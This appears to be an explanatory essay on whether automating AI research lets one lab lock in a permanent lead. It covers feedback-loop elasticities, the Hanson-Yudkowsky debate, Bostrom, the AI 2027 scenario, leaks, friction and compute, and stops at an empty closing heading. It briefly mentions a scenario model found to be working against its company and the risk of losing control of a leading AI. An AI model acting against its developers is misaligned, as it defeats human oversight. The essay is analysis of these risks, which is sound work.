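# Automated AI research and whether one lab's lead can become permanent

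## What a lead in AI research is, and where the dispute began

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. The frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest current capability, already use their best models to help build the next ones. A better model may speed up the research that produces a still better one, so some people expect the leading lab's advantage to become permanent. Others expect rivals to keep catching up, or think the lab with the most money and computing power will end up ahead regardless of which lab automates first. People were arguing about this long before such models existed, and much of the disagreement depends on what they mean by a lead.

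### How a lab builds a better model

A lab can make its models more capable either by using more compute (chips, data centres and power) for training or by raising its algorithmic efficiency, so that reaching a given capability takes less training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gains in efficiency with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

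A lab can get more compute largely by spending more money, but efficiency comes from research, which runs in a cycle. A researcher has an idea, such as a different way of feeding data to a model during training. Someone designs a small experiment to test it, writes the code, runs it on a share of the lab's chips, makes sure it doesn't crash, reads the results and decides whether the idea deserves a bigger trial. The changes that survive go into the next large training run. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by a Georgetown University research centre, divides this work between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get compute. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running and collect data. The report also ranks the tasks roughly by how hard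 they look to automate, starting with engineering as the easiest, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership.

AI systems now do much of the lower-level work in AI research, at least at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude also matches or beats skilled people at running experiments that someone else has specified.

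The evidence on higher-level research tasks is mixed. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale from the weak supervisor's own performance to that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap in 800 combined hours of work, using roughly $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

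Anthropic also looked at the small decisions in research sessions. When a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Anthropic's best model in April 2026 proposed a better next step 64% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude. When the researcher had made a strong move, the models proposed a better one only about 20% of the time. So people still pick the problems, decide which results to trust and abandon dead ends. They also review the code, and Anthropic reports that this review has become a new bottleneck. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before.

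This creates a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model does more of the research, and the research produces better algorithms. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on its strength, which economists measure with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, today's algorithmic efficiency affects the rate of new improvements in two ways. The direct effect is that past discoveries make the next one easier or harder to find. The indirect effect is that efficiency raises the AI's capability, which raises the pace of research. The strength of the indirect effect is the product of its two elasticities. If the direct effect and this product add up to more than one, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps getting faster with no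 growth in staff or compute.

In an invented example, the direct elasticity is 0.3, the effect of efficiency on capability is 0.5, and the effect of capability on research is 0.8. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, so the growth rate falls over time even though AI is doing research. If the effect of capability on research is 1.5 instead, the total is 1.05, and growth speeds up for as long as the elasticities hold. They may well not hold, because a shortage of chips, data or good human judgement would lower them.

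### What it means to be ahead

Suppose a single score measures the capability of models from two labs, Alder and Birch. Alder's best model scores 100 in January. Alder gains five points a month and reaches 130 in July, when Birch reaches 100.

The capability gap is how much better the leader's model is than the follower's at a given moment, which here is 30 points. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader's model was as good as the follower's is now, which here is six months. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. Birch needs six months if it has to work everything out for itself at Alder's old pace, but only two if it can gain fifteen points a month because Alder has already shown what works.

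A follower can go faster than the leader did because of diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances to rivals by any route. These routes include papers, departing employees, models that anyone can download, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Suppose that in July Alder automates much of its research and starts gaining 20 points a month, while Birch repeats Alder's path exactly six months late. By the following January Alder is at 250 and Birch at 130. The lag is still six months, but the capability gap has grown from 30 points to 120. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) made this point about arms races between states, where rivals only a few months behind could be many technological generations behind in what they can build. If Alder had instead slowed to one point a month in July, the same six-month lag would be a gap of only six points in January,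 and most customers might not notice.

Outsiders may not know how large the gap is. Toner and colleagues report that lab researchers often start using new models before the public gets them, a practice called internal deployment. So Birch may be comparing itself with a model that Alder's staff have already stopped using.

### What it would take for one lab to win

The leader takes everything only if its lead grows, lasts, and turns into market or strategic power. People who argue for a winner-take-all outcome sometimes establish one of these conditions and assume the other two.

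In the example the lead grew, but it may not last. In January Birch reaches the point at which Alder sped up and starts gaining 20 points a month as well. From then on the gap stays at 120 points unless Alder speeds up again, and diffusion would shrink it. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union did so four years later with a great deal of help from spies, as Shulman and Armstrong note. They argue that an AI lead of that length might not end in the same way, because if the speed-up were large enough, the leader could use those four years to lock in its monopoly.

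Conversion is a separate matter because a system that is superb at AI research might be mediocre at drug development or running a factory. In the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants thought it self-evident that a system able to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought it would fall well short without costly data collection in each new field. In many fields, even the top experts have to learn by trial and error, which takes time. Cunningham and colleagues model "narrow" and "broad" capabilities separately for a similar reason. If skills transfer poorly, a lab could be far ahead at building AI for some time before its lead changed much in the outside world, and rivals or governments could use that time to respond.

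### From Good to Bostrom

The feedback loop is an old idea. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published a paper on the "ultraintelligent machine", which could far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

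Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. In the example with a total elasticity of 0.7, AI does research and growth still slows. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection to Good, arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck can stop the explosion even after machines take over the research. Good also compares machines with humanity as a whole, which leaves open whether one builder would have the explosion to itself or many would share it.

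Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about this question at length in late 2008, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

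Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. This was a very strong start for an UberTool, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

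Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what is special about AI, which is how directly its output feeds back into whatever is doing the work. An AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer, whereas a better mouse leaves the engineer's brain unchanged. He also argued that the gains would stay with one project. Two AI systems with different designs store what they learn in different forms, so they can't simply share it, and a change to one system's code is no use to a system with different code. He pointed out that in 2008, people who wrote new AI programs almost never bought ready-made learned content and instead trained from scratch.

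Hanson replied that most technologies go through this stage. He argued that they begin in a wide variety of styles and then settle on common standards. After that, he said, improvements spread from one group to another, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Differences in resources widen the gap, as does any tendency for past wins to help with the next one, while shared standards and information leaks narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added some, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, but the two disagreed about which factors would dominate. They also disagreed about secrecy. Yudkowsky said a two-year takeoff would be fast enough for his argument, and Hanson answered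 that if the AI became visible halfway through, the world might have a year to destroy it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Hanson quoted and disputed the relevant passages on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Bostrom thought the nature of the explosion encouraged a "winner-take-all dynamic" because he expected a takeoff to last anywhere from minutes to years, and rival projects to arrive years or decades apart, as national nuclear and rocket programmes did. If Birch is six months behind Alder, a six-week takeoff at Alder ends before Birch's begins, while a ten-year takeoff overlaps with Birch's for nearly its whole length.

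Hanson could not see how a small team would innovate faster than everyone else combined, which the first project would have to do to take over the world. Better software helps people write better software, but if it helps outsiders nearly as much as insiders, the project gains little on them. By keeping its discoveries secret, the project would also lose revenue it needs to grow.

Neither side's view has fully held up. Yudkowsky relied on the variety of AI designs, but Anthropic now says that all current frontier models use the Transformer, a neural-network design, so a trick that works in one lab has a decent chance of working in another. He had also said that it would count against him, to some degree, if programmers with partial insight and huge amounts of hardware pushed a system smoothly up to human level. That is closer to what the labs did than anything he thought likely. Hanson wrote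 in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", but twelve years later a model was writing most of the new code at one of the leading labs. Those labs are also nothing like the small projects he had in mind.

One remark in Hanson's 2014 post has held up better. He thought most good software ideas go unused until hardware is cheap enough to run them. Anthropic similarly says that if AI systems came to design their own successors, the pace would depend on compute and on how quickly they found ways to use it more efficiently. The winner could then be whoever owns the most chips, a possibility that the 2008 argument mostly passed over.

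This history has led to three positions on today's labs. One is that the first lab to automate its research wins, because its gains in speed compound and rivals never catch up. Another is that leads erode, because ideas leak, each improvement is harder to find than the last, and copying a discovery costs less than making it. The third is that the richest lab wins, even if another lab is ahead, because automated research runs on compute and the lab that can buy the most gains the most.

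## The case that the first lab to automate research stays ahead

The belief that automation will lock in one lab's lead is part of a wider outlook that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine". The paper sorts published statements by AI executives, researchers and analysts into camps. People in the dominance camp expect whoever first builds superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human minds in every field, to stay in control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. People who fear extinction from AI often foresee equally fast progress but doubt that anyone could control the result, in which case no lab would have a meaningful lead.

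Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. According to Lawfare, he claimed that reaching superintelligence first would give the United States or China "a decisive economic and military advantage". Like him, most people who argue that such a lead would be decisive write about countries. The argument that a single lab would stay ahead draws on several writers, and its strongest version has six steps.

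1. AI systems replace scarce researchers. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a non-profit research group, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits". A lab whose models matched those people could run thousands or millions of copies.

2. The best model works for its maker first. Internal deployment gives a lab's own researchers a head start with each new model. Davidson thinks that once models drive most of a lab's progress, labs may routinely keep the newest ones private to stay ahead.

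3. Better models speed up the next generation. Most AI progress is incremental, Anthropic argues: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Models are good at that kind of work. Progress would therefore compound even if people went on choosing the problems, because each person would direct far more research.

4. The capability gap widens. Once AI does most of the research, a lab's pace depends on how good its AI is at research, so the lab with the best model also improves fastest. Amadori and colleagues, who report the doctrine without endorsing it, write that any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time".

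5. The gap widens faster than rivals can copy. Leaks and imitation take time, and meanwhile the leader moves on. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner says that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it.

6. The leader uses its lead to secure it. It could earn more and buy more chips, win a government's backing or, in the doctrine's most extreme form, force all other AI programmes to stop.

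### Amodei's "durable advantage"

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is often quoted in this debate. It argues that the US should keep limiting chip sales to China even though DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just come close to American models at lower cost. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China did not, only the US and its allies would have it, at least for a time.

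Amodei saw "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones. But he wrote that it was "unclear whether the unipolar world will last".

People who quote Amodei tend to leave out his hedge. Amadori and colleagues, for example, quote only his words about the temporary lead to support the claim that even a small lead can become insurmountable. Amodei claimed much less, and he was writing about a coalition of countries with several labs in it. In the same essay he says that every frontier lab regularly finds its own efficiency gains, and that American and Chinese labs would soon adopt any DeepSeek innovations they lacked. Anthropic has made a bolder claim to investors about companies.

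In early 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why the lab with the best coding model had no lasting advantage and the leading labs kept swapping places every few months, if these models made researchers so productive. Amodei replied that the advantage was real but had only just grown large enough to matter. He estimated that coding models gave an overall speed-up of 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, and expected the gains to compound. But he did not expect a monopoly, at least commercially, because he thought the cost of entry would leave three or four firms, as in cloud computing.

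### How the lag changes in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument as a month-by-month story. The other companies are three to nine months behind the leader, a fictional company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain trains its models above all to be good at AI research, and from January 2027 it does not release its best ones publicly.

AI 2027 tracks OpenBrain's speed with a multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress the company makes in one week. It is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which account for about half of normal progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold.

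In AI 2027, the lag between OpenBrain and the other American labs hardly changes in calendar time. In July 2027 the other labs release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind, in the middle of the original range. But OpenBrain now does far more research in six months than it used to. At a multiplier of 1.5, six months of its time is worth nine months of human research. At the speeds the scenario gives for January to June 2027, it is worth about 28 months. By that measure, the capability gap has roughly tripled.

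In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, falls further behind OpenBrain in research progress even as its lag in months shrinks. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the trained parameters of OpenBrain's model, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind. But by then OpenBrain is working at 25 times human speed and DeepCent at 10 times. At OpenBrain's summer pace, two months are worth between 20 and 50 months of human research. Automation is not the only cause of the growing gap, because AI 2027 attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to its chips. DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has 20%.

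In the story, OpenBrain secures its lead over its American rivals through politics. The rivals push for rules to slow it down, but they fail because OpenBrain has the President's support. Officials also draw up a plan to take the rivals' data centres if China threatens America's lead, using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Giving those data centres to OpenBrain would raise its share of the world's compute to 50%. Even so, nobody treats the lead over China as permanent. When researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest model is working against the company, others there argue against pausing it because DeepCent is only two months behind.

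The *AI 2027* team has since moved its dates back, and Eli Lifland, one of its members, now thinks a close race is more likely than a single clear leader. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he explained that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024, and they assumed this would continue. The race looked closer by the time they published, but a big change would have affected the whole story. Lifland adds that they could probably have foreseen a closer race, because OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using much more compute before the others did. The scenario therefore starts with OpenBrain clearly ahead, and automation enlarges that lead.

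### Which steps are premises and which are inferences

The argument has three premises about the industry, any of which could be false: good researchers are scarce, a lab gets first use of its own best model, and rivals copy too slowly. It follows from these premises that the leading lab will build its next generation of models faster and that the gap will widen. The conclusion that the lab will secure its lead also requires that capability brings power.

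Labs pay as if good researchers were scarce. The policy writer Dean Ball points to pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026). But how much extra researchers would help depends on how much is left to find. Ball starts from gains in algorithmic efficiency of about 400% a year. If people have been missing easy gains for lack of time, ten times as many researchers might raise that to 4,000%. If they have already found most of what is practical, automation might raise it only to 480%.

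A lab benefits most from using a model first if it keeps the model to itself. Withholding the model costs revenue, as Hanson pointed out, and investors may conclude that the lab has fallen behind. Most of the people Transformer interviewed in 2025 thought the labs' internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Davidson's prediction that labs will routinely keep models secret will come true only if the extra research is worth more to a lab than the customers it turns away.

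The assumption that proponents defend least is that rivals cannot catch up by copying. Amadori and colleagues do not mention copying when they explain how a small lead becomes insurmountable. Speed does protect the leader from slow copying. If OpenBrain makes a year of progress every month, a rival that needs six months to obtain and rework one of its ideas ends up with something six years old by the standards of human research. But speed doesn't protect the leader from faster copying. DeepCent closed two thirds of its lag largely by theft, and distillation from a newly released model may also give a rival many improvements at once.

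If researchers are the bottleneck, better models should speed up the next generation, unless chips become the bottleneck instead. Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, responds to that worry in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He says that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, and that about half of all AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. On AXRP, Lifland separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. As he recalls it, the group's newer forecasting model predicts that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about fifteenfold, because chips and taste stay fixed. A lab with five times better taste, however, gets five times as much out of the same experiments. The argument that better models speed up research is therefore much safer if AI systems acquire research taste as well as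 coding skill.

The gap widens only under a stronger condition. Amadori and colleagues describe a stage at which AI does most or all of the research and may also have eased the shortages of chips and energy, so the pace of progress depends solely on how good the best AI systems are at research. If Alder and Birch, the two labs in the earlier example, have both reached that stage and nothing passes between them, the capability gap grows every month, and the doctrine is right on that point.

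Alder's lead is not necessarily permanent, because Birch also speeds up when it reaches Alder's old level. The lead becomes permanent only if Alder does something decisive in the meantime. If progress hits hard limits, the gap closes again. *AI 2027* calculates that if human researchers would have hit such limits after five to ten years, AI systems working a hundred times faster would hit them in about 18 to 37 days. Alder would then be stuck at those limits while Birch approached them.

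Whether the lead becomes permanent depends almost entirely on what the leader can do with it while it lasts. Proponents imagine the leader developing cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and swarms of coordinated drones. A superpower might use these to shut down every other AI programme. A company has no army, so it would need a government behind it or a purely commercial way to shut rivals out.

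*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, offers some support for the commercial route, although it models two competing economies rather than two labs. In the model, even a modest early lead compounds into lasting dominance when the feedback from AI progress is strong enough, and the follower can do little to stop it once it has begun. Diffusion and slow investment close the gap when the feedback is weaker. Sytsma also finds that a leader can reach lasting dominance without an intelligence explosion, by learning from wide use of its systems and reinvesting the proceeds.

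Lifland told AXRP that even if several companies had nearly equal models, a company that the government favoured and used all the time could "probably just crush their competitors". In that case, the lab that stays ahead might not be the first one to automate its research.

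## The case that leads in AI erode

People who expect leads to erode can accept that AI speeds up research. Alder, the leading lab in the earlier example, might move very fast and still fail to keep its distance from Birch, for three reasons. Alder's advances may leak, which would help Birch catch up. Each further advance may be harder than the last, so Alder slows down while Birch is still working on easier problems. And a research organisation has frictions that faster coding does not remove, so Alder may never speed up as much as the skill of its models suggests. Leaks and harder problems can each shrink the lead, but friction holds back both labs, so on its own it only stops the lead from growing.

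*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) combines friction, rising research difficulty and leaks in one mathematical model. Burtsev starts with the boost to research that a better AI model could in principle give its lab. He multiplies it by the share that survives testing, training and deployment, which accounts for friction, and divides by the rate at which research gets harder. A small improvement grows from one generation of AI models to the next if the result is above one, and fades if it is below one. In one scenario the potential boost is 3, half of it survives and the hardness is 2, which gives 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. As AI models improve, more of the boost survives and the result rises slightly above one, until growing hardness brings it down again. Leaks are a separate term, the amount by which one lab's gains raise another lab's productivity. Burtsev chose these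 values for illustration, because nobody has measured them.

### How many levels ahead is enough

How much erosion matters depends on how big a lead must be to give a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider this in *Against racing to AGI*, which argues that countries should not race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. They number capability levels, starting with today's frontier at CL-1. They write that people who favour racing seem to imagine some level at which AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone below, including a rival one level down.

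Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a level exists. A leader with very advanced AI might well dominate a rival that has only today's AI, but not one that is slightly behind the leader. To dominate, the leader might need to be at CL-30 while its competitors are at CL-15. One reason is that military strength may depend mostly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which a country cannot build quickly while robotics lags behind software.

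A 15-level gap would be hard to open. If Birch stays six months behind, the gap is the number of levels Alder climbs in six months, so Alder would have to climb one about every 12 days. If Birch is only two months behind, Alder would have to climb one every four days.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to think that nobody will gain a permanent lead in AI. Extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it, and a follower can also learn from the leader's model. Spies can steal the model. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level five means withstanding the most determined operations of powerful states. Quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to raise them to level four or five. A country that sees a rival about to dominate it could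 also sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres.

Theft by spies and attacks on data centres are state actions, so they might keep China close to the United States but would do little to help one American lab catch another. Between American labs, the argument that leads erode rests on catching up being easier than leading.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that none of this is conclusive, since AI might improve the labs' security and gains in algorithmic efficiency might not run into diminishing returns. They also consider the objection that an intelligence explosion could carry the leader up many levels before anyone reacted. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think that under a self-sustaining acceleration, small differences in technical skill between AI companies could become large differences in capability and power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a decisive advantage requires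 somebody to stay in control of the leading AI, and that an explosion makes losing control more likely. That is a reason to doubt that the leader would win, but it doesn't answer the objection that the gap would open, because the leader's loss of control would not help the follower catch up.

### Advances leak

The argument from leaks has the most evidence behind it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, uses it against governments that drop safety rules to get ahead in AI. Abiri says this policy rests on a "durable lead assumption", the belief that a burst of speed can create a gap that rivals cannot quickly close. Defenders of the assumption point to the cost of frontier data centres, American limits on chip exports, and the difficulty customers have in leaving a platform once AI is built into it.

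Abiri replies with data on American and Chinese models from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 at the end of 2024. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 24.3 points to 1.6. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

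These figures show a little less than they seem to. MMLU and MATH both have a maximum score of 100%, so two good models will end up close together even if one is much better. The figures also cover only publicly available models, and they end in February 2025, before AI did much of the labs' research, so they don't measure today's gap.

Abiri describes several ways the gap closed. About two thirds of the new foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) released in 2023 were open source. Meta's LLaMA model leaked that March, and outsiders soon built many other models from it. The same year, an intruder at OpenAI obtained details of its AI development. Researchers also change jobs, and trade secret law can stop them from passing on specific secrets but not from using their general skill and experience at the next lab.

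Abiri's other main explanation is falling cost. Training a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later. This makes it easier for a follower to reach a level the leader has already passed, but it doesn't mean the follower has learned what the leader is doing now.

The best reply from people who expect leads to compound is that these leaks happened while labs were releasing their best models. If labs keep their newest models private, as Davidson predicts, much of the leakage will stop. Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, expects the automation of research to happen almost entirely in private. Labs already guard what they know about it. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic blacked out the most useful evidence behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up because it might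 help other companies. Intruders and departing employees would still carry some ideas out.

In one scenario of Burtsev's model, three labs share very little, the strongest starts exactly at the threshold of one, and their capabilities gradually drift apart. In another, each lab is below the threshold on its own, but they learn so much from one another that the group as a whole is above it. These labs get from human-level AI to something far better in 2.8 years, while the closed labs take 6.1 years. Leaks can therefore speed up the whole field while preventing any one lab from monopolizing the gains.

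### Each advance is harder than the last

Cunningham and colleagues cite the finding that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. They add that studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same pattern when help from AI itself is excluded. Ball gives an example from compute, where roughly a tenfold increase takes a model from 90% reliability to 99%, and another tenfold increase takes it only to 99.9%.

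Rising difficulty can shrink a lead even if the follower never speeds up. In Burtsev's baseline, which has no feedback from AI, research gets harder as models approach a ceiling. The leader covers half the distance to that ceiling in 24 years and 80% of it in 96 years. A rival that follows the same path, always two years behind, trails by about 8% of the whole distance when it sets out and by about 2% when the leader reaches the halfway point.

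One answer is that progress can speed up even as improvements take more and more work, as long as the amount of work being done grows faster still (*From Grind to Grasp*, 2026). Writing, printing and computer networks helped people speed up progress in this way by letting them build on one another's results. A lab that can run thousands of automated researchers has a new way to add work.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI speeds up research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, which happens if the product of three elasticities is above one. The first is the response of algorithmic efficiency to research effort, which they put at about 1. The second is the response of capability to efficiency, which is about 6.5 when they measure capability with an index of benchmark scores compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The third, the response of research effort to capability,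 therefore has to be above 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model that scores one point higher on the index must make the lab's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain per point lower, but they also think it has been rising. On this rough calculation, research is still getting harder faster than AI speeds it up, and the case for runaway progress depends on the gain per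 point continuing to rise.

Even a short burst of progress may be enough for the leader to shut its rivals out. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, AI feedback cuts the time between human-level and far superhuman AI from 72 years to less than six months, and rising difficulty slows progress only after that. A new kind of model could also raise the ceiling and start the process again.

### Frictions that faster coding does not remove

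The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes the argument from friction in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. He says recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement leads to a bigger one, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency. Lambert agrees that models are now central to AI development, but he thinks friction undermines all three conditions. He expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve in hindsight.

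Lambert's first friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one metric, such as a model's error on a test set. But people do not always find a model with a better score more useful, and the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together. He says more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one, lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, software meant to design models automatically, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

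The second is that adding agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions. Lambert refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture under which the part of a job that cannot be split up limits the gain from adding workers. If that part is a tenth of the job, ten workers finish it about five times as fast as one, and a thousand workers less than ten times as fast.

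The third is politics inside the company. Somebody has to decide which projects get money and chips, and Lambert doubts that a lab would let AI models allocate billions of dollars of compute without people involved. He considers this friction small but thinks better models will never remove it.

After about half a year of progress, Lambert (2026) now accepts in *Where I stand on RSI* that designing and running experiments may soon be ten times faster. He doesn't expect the same speedup in coming up with hypotheses or building intuition, because he thinks people's understanding will improve only slightly. A fundamental breakthrough that came from an AI's own imagination would change his mind. Lambert also repeats three AI researchers' forecasts of when their profession would become ten times as productive. John Schulman said about two years, and Beren Millidge found that plausible. Charlie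 O'Neill said five to ten years, because people would still have to absorb the results and choose the next experiment.

People who expect leads to compound can reply that the frictions have not yet stopped the speed-up. Salvaggio reports METR's estimate that AI's help with coding accounts for about 80% of the doubling in pace at Anthropic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI would be unlikely to increase the share that much if extra agents had stopped being useful, although the share may have started out tiny. Still, a doubling is far less than the fiftyfold speed-up of algorithmic research in *AI 2027*, and it fits Lambert's view about as well as the view that leads compound.

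The stronger reply is that frictions affect some labs more than others. If one lab learns to trust its models to choose experiments while its rivals still wait for people to do it, friction holds the rivals back. Lambert himself thinks the field is becoming an oligopoly rather than levelling out, with two or perhaps three labs holding the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Friction might keep those labs close to each other, but it would not help anyone else join them.

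## The case that compute and money decide who gains most

Some people think that a lab's resources will matter more than the quality of its models. An automated researcher is a copy of a model running on chips, so a lab can have as many as it can afford to run. Once AI can do the work of scarce human researchers, a lab can buy research the way it buys equipment. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about AI and the economy, describes this as a world in which labour can accumulate through investment. The best-funded lab might then gain more from automated research than the lab that automated first.

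The number of automated researchers a lab can run depends on its algorithms as well as its chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that better algorithms let a lab run more of them on the same hardware. A lab also has to split its compute among serving customers, running automated researchers, running the experiments they design, and training the next model. Serving customers brings in money, but only the other three uses improve the models directly. If a lab has twice its rival's compute but uses two thirds of it for customers, while the rival uses one third, the two have the same amount left for research.

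### What three times the compute buys

Suppose Alder and Birch have equally good models, both scoring 100, but Birch has three times as much research compute. Birch will probably do less than three times as much research, because copies of one model tend to have similar ideas and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If research output rises as the square root of compute (an elasticity of 0.5), Birch does √3, or about 1.73, times as much research as Alder.

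If Alder gains five points a month, Birch gains about 8.7. After a year, Alder is at 160 and Birch is at 204. Birch has paid three times as much for 73% more research. It would need four times Alder's compute to work twice as fast as Alder, and a hundred times Alder's compute to work ten times as fast.

If Alder has a six-month head start, worth 30 points, Birch closes the capability gap by about 3.7 points a month and catches up in a little over eight months. If a better model counts like extra chips, Alder's model has to produce three times as much research per chip to keep Birch from catching up. People who expect the first lab to automate research to gain more than the richest lab think the best model will be worth more than a threefold difference in compute, and those who favor the richest lab disagree.

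The answer also depends on the assumption that research output rises as the square root of compute. If it rises as the fourth root, Birch does only 1.32 times as much research and needs 19 months to catch up. Nobody knows the true exponent, partly because researchers disagree about how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

### From a better model to more chips and back

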